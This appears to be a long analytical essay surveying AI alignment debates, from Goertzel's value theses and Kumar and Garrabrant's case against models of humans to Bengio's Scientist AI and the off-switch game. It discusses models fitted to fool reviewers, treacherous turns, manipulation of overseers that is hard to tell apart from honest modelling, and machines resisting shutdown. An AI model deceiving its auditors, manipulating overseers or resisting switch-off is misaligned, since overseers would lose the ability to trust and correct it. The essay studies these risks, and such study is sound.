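The Value Learning Thesis covers AGI only up to human level, and Goertzel proposed a Value Evolution Thesis for what comes afterwards. It concerns an AGI with a human value system, including a belief in substrate independence, the idea that what matters about a mind is its pattern and not the material it runs on. The AGI also improves itself conservatively, studying each change beforehand and undoing any that are obviously bad. Goertzel claims that the range of minds it might become, and the likelihood of each, will closely resemble what would come from a population of humans with the same values who upgraded themselves with the same care.

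Goertzel expected both to end up with values radically different from today's. Each new mind would be acceptable to the one before it, but small changes add up, and the result might look bizarre or outrageous to a distant ancestor. This did not worry him, because he thinks human values would be unrecognisable in a thousand years even without AGI. He called this gradual change an "unusual kind of 'human-friendliness'", but the only kind one can sensibly ask for.

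Many people want humans who choose not to upgrade themselves to be able to go on living, and Goertzel said in 2010 that he wanted this too. The thesis doesn't assure this, because it compares AGIs with upgraded humans, and nobody knows how upgraded humans would treat those who don't upgrade.

Goertzel's hopes for a well-raised AGI are also in some tension with his review of Bostrom. He argued there that the winners of a struggle between superintelligent systems would probably be those that did not care about preserving their goals or identity and simply built the most powerful successors they could. An AGI that carefully checked every change against human values would be at a disadvantage in such a struggle. Goertzel can reply that he does not find a simple competition of this kind very likely, but his hopes then depend on that forecast.

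Goertzel called both theses vaguely stated and "only very weakly justified at this stage", and said much the same of Bostrom's two. By February 2016, when he presented the theses formally in *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (Goertzel, 2016), he described his own as far from proven, but more solid and more relevant to the future of AGI than Bostrom's.

### Studying early systems

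Goertzel expects experiments to settle much of this. In 2010 he proposed that researchers first build early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot butlers. They would study how these systems think and how ethically they behave, and use the results to develop a theory of both. Humanity would then decide whether to go ahead with a superhuman system, pause because of the risks, or build an "AGI Nanny", a system of limited ambition that would watch over the human race and stop dangerous technologies from getting out of control.

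In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee a friendly AGI. They argued that people could still improve the odds, and so did not have to choose between holding AGI back and plunging recklessly into the unknown.

In 2015 Goertzel applied this approach to what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to attack. He couldn't rule this out, but he saw no reason to think it especially likely. He suggested looking for it in AI systems below the human level, to find out when they turn on their makers and whether a closer relationship with their makers makes this rarer.

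Such experiments could teach people a lot and are a better guide than intuitions about mind space. They are least informative about a system that behaves well only while it is weak. The plan also needs time between the early systems and the superhuman ones. Goertzel thought in 2010 that AI would reach a dangerous level of intelligence fairly gradually, but he also expects progress to speed up sharply once AGI reaches the human level. Most of the useful study would therefore have to happen before then, on systems that may differ from the superhuman ones.

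Goertzel's general direction had support from people more worried than he was. A survey of responses to AGI risk that Yampolskiy (2015) posted on his blog identified value learning and human-like architectures as the most promising long-term approaches. For the medium term, though, it favoured measures that included confining AGIs and regulating them, and Goertzel has little faith in regulation.

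### Human-like does not mean safe

Some children grow up to be murderers or tyrants, even though people raised them. One reader of the 2012 dialogue between Muehlhauser and Goertzel remarked that if humans are themselves only "somewhat" friendly to human values, this is an argument for caution. Another described a possible reply, that the problem is a lack of intelligence, since clever people seem to behave better on the whole. A third doubted this, because most people think their own group is unusually moral, and because clever people with worldly ambitions are among the most conspicuously amoral.

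A supporter who commented on Goertzel's 2025 essay granted that a well-raised AGI might turn out to be a psychopath. He added that parents run the same risk with human children, and that good parenting helps in both cases. It surely does help, but parents can accept the risk partly because a child who turns out badly will live among billions of people with similar abilities, who can usually stop him. The worst such people in history escaped that check by gaining power, and a superhuman AGI might escape it through ability alone.

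Goertzel's remedy is to have many AGIs. He expects open-source development to produce several in different places, which will have to coordinate with each other. He calls it "open to debate" whether this would prevent disasters better than a single project, but guesses that it would. Having many AGIs would protect people only if enough of the AGIs cared about them.

Building an AGI with a human-like design does not remove the problem either. Goertzel himself described child development as the product of genes that become active only at certain stages and of what teachers and the world provide at each stage. This suggests that upbringing works on children because they inherit mechanisms that respond to it. An AGI has no such inheritance, so its designers would have to build a substitute for mechanisms that nobody understands in detail.

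Goertzel does not want OpenCog to be exactly like people. He expected it to reason more consistently than they do, with less wishful thinking and less favouritism towards its own tribe. People care far more about a starving child in front of them than about one on the other side of the world, and he did not expect a consistent system to share this bias. Losing the bias may be an improvement, but the same partiality leads people to put humans ahead of other beings, and an AGI that set out to increase joy throughout the universe might not do so. The separate goal of human fulfilment would offset this to some extent, depending on how much weight the programmers gave it.

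Goertzel also noticed that the values he predicted for OpenCog were essentially his own. In an earlier essay, he had explained that by a "positive" force in the universe he meant one "in accordance with Ben Goertzel's value system". But if designers can pass on their values, designers with bad values can do so too. Goertzel accepts this, as his worry about "nasty humans" shows. In 2015 he granted that a terrorist group or a dictator could copy open-source AGI code and do terrible things with it, but he strongly suspected that they would make slower progress than the worldwide community of developers.

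That may hold for terrorists, but it does not cover the companies and armies in the technological mainstream. In 2025 he himself criticised systems built only to maximise a company's profit or a military's success. "Nobody is building a random mind" is true of these systems too, but it gives no reason to think them safe.

### Stupid goals

Goertzel has another reason to doubt that a superintelligence would pursue something pointless. In the 2012 dialogue he imagined a machine whose goal is to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He called this a stupid goal, "somehow out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by the standards of someone with other goals, and that he didn't know what harmony with the cosmos meant. He thought the machine unlikely to change its goal, because a machine that judges its plans by how many Mickey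 Mouses they produce will reject a plan to give up that goal.

Goertzel admitted that he could not define the idea rigorously. His "first rough stab" was that a highly intelligent system that interacts freely with the universe, and can revise its top-level goals from experience, is very unlikely to end up with that goal. He also doubted that any real system could pursue one explicit goal so strictly, because doing so takes a lot of computation. Much of its behaviour would come from processes that no explicit goal controls, and these might shift it away from some goals and towards others.

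The second point is serious, since nobody has shown that a powerful mind must be a single-minded maximiser. But his definition covers only systems that revise their goals in the way he describes, and Muehlhauser had asked whether a machine would do so. He also identifies a goal that such systems would abandon, but doesn't establish what they would pursue instead. A mind could lose interest in Mickey Mouse and take up a grand and subtle goal that still had no place for people.

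### What Goertzel has said since 2024

Goertzel's position has barely changed. In May 2024 he published a post, *Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept*, in which he expressed more strongly his old doubt that proofs of safety are feasible. A year later, in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)* (2025), he described human values as self-contradictory, incoherent and always changing. He thought an AGI's values could be more coherent but would change too, and hoped for "give and take" between the two.

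His 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on circumstances than his early essays had. He wrote that a system's effects will depend on its design, who owns it and what it does early on. He also worried about the years before superintelligence. He fears terrorism and fascist crackdowns if automation destroys jobs faster than new ones appear, and he thinks an AGI that develops in such a world may learn the wrong things from it.

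Goertzel also offered new evidence in the reply, writing that developers can meaningfully influence how language models behave through training, which "hints that value learning is tractable". This counts against the idea that a system's values are a matter of chance. But he also presented language models as proof that intelligence and values are not independent, and the evidence points against that claim. If training can push an equally capable model towards kindness or cruelty, then intelligence by itself determines very little about its values.

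He supported the link between intelligence and compassion by comparing species. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate, and humans extend their compassion more widely than most other mammals do. A reader of the 2012 dialogue had already argued against this, saying that humans are friendlier than chimpanzees but less friendly than bonobos, and that niceness has no clear relation to intelligence across species.

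In his later debate with Shapira, Goertzel called the orthogonality thesis "very dishonest and misleading", but he also said that even an AI below the human level could kill everybody, and that buggy code connected to the most powerful weapons might be enough. He said a superintelligence could well become compassionate even if it started out "kind of nasty", though he had tried to convince himself of this and had not quite managed it. If it were true, upbringing would hardly matter. Since he is not convinced, his optimism depends on people raising these systems well, and on enough of the people who build them wanting to.

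## The view that safer systems would know little about people

Goertzel wanted AGIs to develop in constant contact with people. In a 2019 post, Kumar and Garrabrant gave six reasons for also working on systems that become highly capable without learning much about people. They did not think these reasons were decisive.

Kumar and Garrabrant started from the difference between what people would want on reflection and how they judge whether they are getting it. Someone approves a plan because it looks good with the time and information available. A developer can train a model to predict that approval quite accurately, but nobody has direct access to what people would want on reflection. Kumar and Garrabrant feared that a system fitted closely to human approval would end up doing things that people approve of but would not want on reflection. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that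 a measure becomes a worse guide once somebody optimises for it.

Their six reasons differ greatly in how much one has to assume and in which property causes the trouble. Some apply to any system that knows a lot about people, and others only to one that cares about people or resembles them.

### Checking work that was made to please the checker

Suppose a team wants an AGI to design the mass transit system for a new city. The team is not certain that the AGI is safe, so it first runs the AGI in a sandbox, a closed test environment, on data from an invented city and then from some stranger ones. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and measurements. Should the team now use the AGI for the real city?

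Kumar and Garrabrant thought people could judge an AGI's designs more reliably if it had no model of humans. If it knows about trains and almost nothing about the people reviewing its train designs, a design that looks good probably looks good because it is good. If it also knows what reviewers like, its designs may be partly suited to winning their approval.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a system produces 1,000 designs, half of them good, and reviewers pass 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 475 good and 50 bad designs pass, so a design that passes has about a 90% chance of being good. Now suppose a different system, which has been fitted to the reviewers, produces the same mix, but 80% of its bad designs pass. Then 475 good and 400 bad designs pass, and the chance drops to about 54%. The team has learned almost nothing from the review, since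 half of the designs were good to begin with.

In general,

odds that a passed design is good = odds before the review × (pass rate of good designs ÷ pass rate of bad designs).

The review multiplies the odds by 9.5 in the first case and by about 1.2 in the second. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted an independent audit, one that the system has not been fitted to pass.

The calculation assumes that both systems produce the same share of good designs. A system that understands passengers might well produce more. But if 80% of its bad designs still passed the review, about 89% of all its designs would have to be good for a design that passed to be as likely to be good as in the first case. The team would then be relying on the system and hardly at all on its own review.

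For knowledge of reviewers to spoil an audit, something must also push the system towards pleasing them, as training on human ratings does. Kumar and Garrabrant admitted that a weaker push exists even without a human model. When a design fails the review, engineers adjust the system and try again, so the version they accept may be one that happened to fool them. With the 10% pass rate above, the chance that at least one of ten bad designs gets through is about 65%. Kumar and Garrabrant considered this less worrying than the pressure inside training, which acts on the system far more often. They compared the two kinds of system to a student who learns the subject and one who learns past exam papers. A high mark is much weaker evidence of what the second student knows.

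OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) contains a small real example. The company trained GPT-2, an early language model, to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 comparisons in which people picked the best of four summaries. The model learned to copy, and only 2.5% of the sentences in its news summaries did not appear in the original article. The raters strongly preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but the researchers thought the human summaries were better. The researchers suspected that raters wanted to work quickly and that copied text is quick to check. Copying did at least keep the summaries accurate for 29 of the 30 news articles that the researchers checked.

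GPT-2 did not plan to fool anyone and did not need to understand its raters deeply, so the argument about audits is the strongest of the six. It assumes only that training rewards approval and that human judgement is the main check on the result. The argument is weaker where another check exists. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where verifying a candidate solution takes very little effort, with biomedical research, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A proof-checking program will reject a false proof even if the proof would persuade a person. A transit system is more like a drug, because the only full test is to build it and see how well it works for people.

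### When something goes wrong in the code

Developers might work out exactly how to build a safe AGI and then make a mistake in building it. Kumar and Garrabrant imagined all the systems that differ slightly from the intended one. Ideally, all of them would be safe. They argued that a faulty system is more dangerous if it contains detailed information about human preferences, since its faulty behaviour may then depend on that information.

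Their toy example is a system whose score has its sign reversed. A puzzle-solving system would then try to fail at puzzles, while a system that scored the world by human values would try to bring about what people most want to avoid.

Something like this happened to OpenAI in the GPT-2 project. Besides the summaries, the researchers trained models to continue a piece of text in a cheerful way. They rewarded the model for text that raters were likely to approve of, and a penalty kept its writing close to ordinary language. A change to the code accidentally reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but with both reversed, the text stayed fluent. The instructions told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, a result the researchers called "not gibberish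 but maximally bad output". They were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only when it had finished.

The model could be trained to produce the worst text only because its training signal contained information about what people disliked. In this respect the case supports Kumar and Garrabrant. But the fault was obvious to anyone who read a sample, and the model could only write text. OpenAI suggested a safeguard that would have let a rater halt the training, like the cord that lets any worker in a Toyota factory stop the production line. The episode makes it plausible that similar mistakes will happen in larger projects, but it doesn't show whether one could go unnoticed in a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

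A reversed sign can also be dangerous in a system that doesn't model minds. A company that makes drug-discovery software once deliberately set its model to look for harmful molecules. Within six hours the model had generated one of the most potent chemical weapons known, along with many other molecules that it predicted would be deadlier. To do this, it only had to predict what poisons the body. Keeping human preferences out of a system therefore removes only one of the ways a bug could cause a disaster.

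Manipulation is another risk that Kumar and Garrabrant listed under bugs. The team in the transit example intended to review the designs, but it may have no plan to check whether the AGI is also breaking into a supposedly secure computer, hiding what it does or manipulating the staff. A good psychological model would help the AGI do all of these by letting it predict which loopholes people overlook and how they react. Kumar and Garrabrant wrote that modelling people is "very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small error could turn modelling into manipulation. Unlike the argument about audits, this one assumes that the system has an aim that manipulation would serve. Bostrom's argument about intermediate aims gives one reason to expect that.

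The remaining risk in this group is that other actors could threaten the system, even if developers have given it exactly the right values. A hostile government or another AI could exploit an AGI's concern for people by threatening to hurt many of them unless it did as it was told. An AGI that cared only about proving theorems would be unmoved. For this risk to matter, the AGI must hold the right values, someone must be able to make a credible threat, and the AGI must be inclined to give in, which is a lot to assume. Parents are open to the same kind of threat, and we don't conclude that they should care less about their children. Giving the AGI a policy of refusing to give in to threats seems a better remedy than making it indifferent to people.

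### People and agents inside the model

Kumar and Garrabrant's other two reasons depend on the claim that a system that models human preferences is more likely to simulate something human-like.

"Mind crime" is Bostrom's term for mistreating beings that exist inside a computer and matter morally, for instance because they can feel pain. Suppose a system predicts how a patient will take terrible news by running a very detailed simulation of the patient. If the simulation shares whatever makes the patient's suffering matter, the system has made somebody suffer to make a prediction. It might do this thousands of times to compare different wordings. This could happen even if the system were perfectly obedient and harmed nobody outside the computer.

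This argument holds only if a computation can have experiences, which philosophers dispute, and if predicting people well takes simulations detailed enough to have them. The software that picks advertisements predicts people crudely, and few people would worry that it has feelings. So the argument is much stronger against detailed models of people than against rough ones, and it concerns a different kind of harm from human extinction.

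The worry about unexpected agents is that part of the system might begin to pursue its own aims. People choose actions for their expected consequences, so a system that predicts people may come to contain a planner, just as searching for good moves helps to predict a good chess player's next move. The developers did not ask for this planner and may not know its aims. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that modelling human preferences makes this problem only slightly more likely, so by their estimate it adds little to the case for systems that know little about people.

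### Garrabrant's later reason

Kumar wrote the 2019 post after Garrabrant, in his own words, "ranted" at him about the subject. By 2021, when he spoke with Shah, Garrabrant thought the post had left out the strongest reason, which has to do with what people can see when they look inside a system.

He still thought that modelling people is close to manipulating them, by which he now mainly meant that an overseer would find the two hard to tell apart. He guessed that after twenty years of serious effort researchers might be able to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. But he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models its overseers for legitimate reasons from one that is trying to manipulate them.

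If researchers find an AI predicting how the chief engineer will react to its report, they may not be able to tell whether it is trying to explain itself clearly or to mislead her, because most of the computation could be the same in both cases. But an AI that only designs turbine blades has no need to predict anyone's reactions, so its overseers can treat any sign that it is doing so as a warning, without having to work out the motive.

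Garrabrant's proposal improves on the 2019 argument about manipulation because it doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely a system is to turn manipulative. It is most useful if the tools for inspecting AI systems become good enough to show whether a system is thinking about people, but not good enough to show what a prediction is for. Overseers with poorer tools would get no warning, while those with better tools could allow human models and forbid only their misuse. Shah agreed that overseeing a system gets harder as its task comes closer to manipulation, but he was much more hopeful about oversight in general.

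Garrabrant also saw that a ban on thinking about people might not go far enough. A participant in the discussion pointed out that a system that understood agents in general could attack its operators without knowing they were human. Garrabrant called thinking about agents "already scary", though less so than thinking about people. He did not know whether a system could become very powerful without thinking about agents, and he thought many safety plans would fail if it couldn't.

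He also saw a danger in systems that don't learn from people how to reason. Such a system has to find its own way of reasoning through a long process of trial and selection, rather like evolution, and it might end up reasoning in an alien way that nobody could follow. He was not sure which danger was greater. He didn't think any existing plan was likely to work, so he wanted researchers to study both kinds of system.

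### The difficulties that Kumar and Garrabrant admit

A system that knows little about people may be hard to use well. Kumar and Garrabrant asked what someone should do with a superhuman system that proves theorems or manufactures things atom by atom. Giving access to everyone, or to a few people, would not obviously produce a future that people value.

Users of such a system would also have to tell it precisely what to do. Someone who asks for the transit system with the shortest average journey may get one that ignores outlying districts and has no lifts for people in wheelchairs. Human planners would know to avoid this without being told. Developers increasingly let machines work out such requirements for themselves, but machines need a model of people to do so. Without one, people have to specify each useful task completely, in terms that don't rely on an understanding of human wishes,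 possibly with help from other systems that don't model people either.

AI systems also get information about people from their tasks. A transit system exists to carry passengers, so a description of the job of running one reveals something about them. Even an abstract puzzle contains some traces of its designer, particularly if the designer chose it to represent a problem that people care about. Developers therefore probably can't keep a system completely ignorant of people, but they can hope to keep its knowledge of them small.

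The last difficulty is competition. Modelling people, or copying parts of how they think, may be the best way to make a system good at many jobs, in which case developers who avoided it would fall behind their competitors.

Kumar and Garrabrant concluded that developers should decide early whether a system will model people. To the extent that modelling people is a good idea, they wrote, it is important to do it very well, and to the extent that it's a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all. A system that does it halfway could know enough about its users to mislead them but too little to understand what they need. This is plausible for some tasks, though it is hard to square with the admission that a little information always leaks in.

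They listed some existing research that does not rely on human models, such as work on safely interrupting a system, confining it or measuring its side effects. But they noted that measuring side effects is most useful for systems that act in the real world, which will probably need to model people anyway. They also thought some techniques built around human feedback might work if an algorithm supplied the feedback instead.

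### STEM AI

One response to these difficulties is to choose tasks that hardly involve people. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described such a system, called STEM AI (for science, technology, engineering and mathematics), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems from these fields and use transparency tools, which examine what goes on inside a network, to make sure that it did not model anything else. The hope is that a system without complex models of human behaviour would be much less able to trick us.

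Hubinger did not think that the choice of subject would make the system friendly. He expected that the best possible STEM AI would still have intermediate aims that put it at odds with people. The plan is to keep the system from reaching that point, which its ignorance of people is supposed to make easier. He pointed out that a model that thinks only about permitted subjects could still build another model that thinks about forbidden ones, so developers would need a further safeguard. They might prevent the model from searching internally for ways to reach a goal, or limit any such search to the immediate step.

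A STEM AI could be extremely valuable. Hubinger mentioned protein folding and nanotechnology, and thought the economic gains could easily exceed those from any other form of advanced AI. But it is the only one of his eleven proposals that could not help with alignment research, because making AI systems serve people requires thinking about people. It might speed up technology, including the technology for building more dangerous AI, without making anyone better at controlling it. Hubinger suggested using it for work that could help indirectly, such as whole-brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into a computer. Garrabrant had a similar idea about brain scanning. But an emulated brain is about as detailed a human model as anyone could make, so this plan would only delay modelling people until better tools were available.

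In 2020 it was unclear whether machine learning would do well enough in science for such a system to be worth building. That doubt has largely gone, but developers automating science have mostly not isolated their systems from people. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that carries out research from the first idea to the finished manuscript. One of the system's papers passed peer review for a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. A STEM AI would never have to persuade a reviewer. Peer review is also the kind of human audit that Kumar and Garrabrant worried about.

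The strongest case for a STEM AI today is in mathematics, where a program can check the answers and nobody has to describe what people want. Zitnik notes that methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved results on mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In biology, an AI has to learn from sparse, late and noisy results, and Zitnik imagines scientists choosing which experiments to pursue. This gives people more control over the research, but it also brings the AI back into contact with people.

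### Training in artificial worlds

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that a system could learn in a virtual world that a program generates from rules, instead of from human writing and video. It might explore millions of such worlds, each with different physical laws, and become good at experiment and inference without coming across a description of a person. Programs that learned Go by playing against themselves are a modest precedent. In the 2021 discussion, Garrabrant thought something similar might work for parts of mathematics, and perhaps for physics inside a simulation, though he called specifying this "super hard".

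The worlds would still contain some evidence of people, because people would write the rules. If every puzzle had a solution and the puzzles got steadily harder, a clever enough system might infer that somebody had arranged them, though it would learn far less about people than it would from a library of novels. The greater problem is that much of what makes current models useful comes from human text, and Shah thought it would usually be much easier for a system to learn general reasoning from people than to rediscover it.

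Artificial worlds have so far been more useful for testing models than for keeping them from learning about people. ARIA (2026), a British government agency that funds ambitious research, explored whether models can design experiments with made-up instruments to discover hidden rules. This is a good test of whether a model can reason about something it has never read about, but a model trained on human text still knows about people when it takes the test.

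### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, shares some of these fears but has chosen a different remedy. His Scientist AI would know a great deal about people but have no goals. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. One of LawZero's design principles is that understanding, however deep, can be separated from any preference about how the world turns out.

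*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the danger in current AI systems to how developers train them. A model that learns to imitate human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and rewarding it for gaining people's approval teaches it to influence those people. The Scientist AI is meant to avoid both problems.

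Its training data would distinguish what people say from whether it is true. If an investment manager emails a client that the money will arrive on Friday, the system records that the manager said so, with the source and date. It treats the claim that the money will arrive as a separate statement and estimates its probability from all its evidence. The system can therefore learn that the manager is probably lying, and even how the lie works, without learning to lie itself. Its central component, the Predictor, only estimates how likely such statements are to be true.

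Bengio and his colleagues also require the training to be "consequence-invariant", which means that developers may not reward or select a Predictor based on what happens after it answers. The Predictor can forecast that an answer would cause a panic, but it has never been rewarded or selected for causing or preventing one. Separate code, which people can inspect, determines how its answers are used. A guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of harm by more than a set margin.

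The safety case has a formula at its centre. In words,

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of error × how far training can increase that share.

As an illustration with invented numbers, if at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous at any level of error, and training can raise that share at most a thousandfold, then the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. Bengio and his colleagues expect the share to be tiny because serious harm would require many false reassurances that fit together, and a Predictor is very unlikely to produce them by accident. They expect the increase to be limited because nothing in the training rewards harmful consequences.

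This is also a counting argument, but unlike the random-mind argument, it includes a term for what training does. Bengio and his colleagues prove only the inequality. They argue that both factors are small, but no one has measured either in a working system.

In discussing another proposal, Hubinger argued that it is hard to separate predicting from planning, because a model that can say which action would be best for someone must in some way search for good actions. The same difficulty applies here. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden planner could form inside the Predictor, but they argue that it would have to keep making coordinated errors to do serious harm, and that the training penalises such errors.

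The design addresses Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits fairly well. The Predictor has information about reviewers, but its training does not reward it for pleasing them. The risk of manipulation is harder to remove. Someone could write a short program that uses the Predictor to forecast how a particular voter would respond to each of ten thousand messages and then sends the most effective one. The program would manipulate the voter even though every prediction was honest. Bengio and his colleagues exclude deliberate misuse from their safety case, along with the safety of any agent built on the Predictor. A sign error also remains a danger, because a guardrail with its test reversed would approve the most harmful proposals, though it would not generate any itself. And if very detailed models of people can suffer, the Predictor's models could too.

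*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that most attempts to make AI safe by design differ considerably from the standard way of training leading models. The Scientist AI does too, and much of it is still to be built. Bengio and his colleagues say what the step that converts ordinary text into dated claims must achieve, but they don't give a finished method for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the safety case rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. In July 2026 NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) plans to use to train and evaluate the main components at scale.

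According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero intends to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The Scientist AI will first be used to monitor other AI systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and block actions that are too likely to cause harm. To do this well, it will have to predict what people would do with another system's answer and how that answer might hurt them. This requires a much richer model of people than Kumar and Garrabrant wanted a system to have.

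## The view that a safe system has to model people

Shah agreed with much of the reasoning in Kumar and Garrabrant's 2019 post but not with its conclusion. In comments on the post, he argued that AI systems will contain models of humans and that safety researchers should work out how to deal with those models.

Shah's main reason was that a system needs a lot of information to pick out the few behaviors people want from the enormous number possible. Each bit of information halves the number of possibilities, so ten bits cut a million to about a thousand, and twenty cut it to about one. Telling a system to prefer plans with little impact on the world gives it only a few bits. Shah thought the most useful systems would be those that get the most bits about what people want and interpret them correctly. Such systems must understand people very well, even if nobody can point to a separate model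 of people inside them. Developers who keep the information out will get a less useful system.

The random-mind argument leaves out a selection factor, which can also be expressed in bits. A design process that favours friendly minds by a factor of ten million supplies about 23 bits. Shah's argument is weakest for jobs that are easy to define, such as proving a theorem.

Shah also doubted that avoiding human models would help in many futures, because developers compete with each other. Very strong global coordination could solve the competition problem. Otherwise, one group would have to get so far ahead that it could use its AI to stop everyone else from building dangerous systems. That AI would have to help the group take control of the world without being able to predict how anyone would react. Shah thought this would limit the group to plans that people had come up with themselves, perhaps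 ones that used a powerful new technology.

### Overseeing how a system reasons

In his 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Shah argued that how much a system learns about people depends mainly on its task and much less on where its feedback comes from. A marketing system has to learn what makes people buy things even if a computer program does all the scoring, while a physics system needs to learn much less about people even if people train it.

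They mostly discussed iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to repeatedly train systems to learn from human experts who have AI helpers. Shah thought this could produce an extremely capable physics system that knew little about people. Garrabrant pointed out that the experts would also oversee the system's reasoning, which would give it information about them whatever the task.

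Shah accepted this and made it more precise. Feedback on results can be quite independent of people, for example when it depends only on whether a predicted measurement was right. Process feedback scores how a system reached its answer as well as the answer itself. Nobody has a formula for good reasoning, so this feedback has to rely on people's own sense of it, which gives the system information about them. Using made-up numbers, Shah guessed that process feedback might multiply a physics system's information about people by ten but add only about 1% to a marketing system's. He said he had not appreciated this point when the conversation began.

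He still wanted process feedback, because a system that never gets any might reason in ways that nobody intended. Suppose developers train a system to design reactors and score each design in a simulator. The system might learn physics, or it might learn to exploit errors in the simulator. Reviewers cannot tell which from the scores alone, but they might notice an exploit if they follow the system's reasoning. However, their feedback also teaches the system what reviewers find convincing, which is the problem Kumar and Garrabrant raised about audits.

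Shah expected oversight to be good enough to stop a system from manipulating its overseers. He meant a combination of methods, including deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, searches for signs of deception inside the network, and checks on what the system would have done in other situations. His case depends heavily on this forecast, because if the methods are poor, process feedback will teach a system more about its overseers but give them little control over it.

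He also argued that a system's ignorance of people would not protect anyone for long. He agreed that a STEM AI somewhat more intelligent than people would be less risky than one trained with human oversight, but he thought a vastly more intelligent one would be more risky. A system with goals may seek more resources, which gives it a reason to study the outside world, including people. It could learn about them very quickly and then attack. If developers had instead overseen its reasoning, they could at least hope to have given it the goal of helping. Garrabrant replied that he did not want to rely on such systems forever.

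Shah conceded that AI can do some excellent science without modelling people, such as AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes. By the end he was a little more interested in work on avoiding human models, but he still would not have put resources into it, because he thought the overseen route was more than a hundred times as likely to work. His wish to steer AI towards physics and away from marketing is consistent with this, because he thought the task mattered most, and developers can choose the task without giving up process feedback.

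### Assistance games

Shah wanted people to use models of humans to supervise a system. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have tried to make a model of humans part of the system's reason for accepting correction.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, describes two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning to give machines human values. In this existing technique, a machine watches somebody act and infers what that person is trying to achieve. First, the machine would adopt the person's goals as its own, so a robot that watched people make their morning coffee would want coffee for itself. Second, the technique assumes that people behave as they would if no robot were there. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because she never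 shows the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot is left on the hotplate.

In what researchers now call an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same surroundings and get the same reward, which depends on goals that only the person knows. The machine starts with a prior, a probability for each set of goals the person might have, and revises it as it watches what she does. The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total reward, so the machine has a reason to learn the person's goals and she has a reason to teach them, without either being told to.

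One of their examples shows why teaching matters. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she acts as she would alone, she makes two paperclips, and a machine that learns only that she prefers paperclips makes 90 more, for a total value of about 47.8. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.04 less, but a machine that infers she values the two almost equally makes 50 of each, which adds 3.2 to the value of its items and brings the total to 51.

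The machine can interpret a person's actions correctly only if it has a good idea of how people teach. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that what a machine should conclude from an action depends on the person's whole strategy, including what she would have done if her goal had been different. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues found a much faster way to solve these games, which also let them drop the assumption that people are perfectly rational. In the larger games they could then solve, the person taught the machine, and the machine treated her actions as teaching.

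Assistance games make clear how knowing about people could help a machine serve them. But the machine pursues the person's goals because the game defines her reward as its own. Sotala's opponents wanted a machine that tries to do what people mean, and an assistance game is a mathematical description of such a machine, which someone still has to build.

### Why an uncertain machine would accept being switched off

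Bostrom's argument about intermediate aims suggests that a machine with almost any goal will try to stay switched on. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

In their game, a machine is considering an action that is worth U to a person, where U is negative if the action would harm her. The machine is not sure what U is. It can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also defer, which means that it proposes the action and waits while the person decides whether to allow it or switch the machine off. A perfectly rational person who knows what U is allows the action if U is at least zero and otherwise presses the switch. Deferring therefore yields whichever is larger, U or 0. If E stands for the average over everything the machine thinks U might be, then

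value of deferring = E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The right-hand side is the value of the better of the other two options. Deferring is never worse, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0. It is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to an action being worth +10 and 0.4 to its being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because she allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad.

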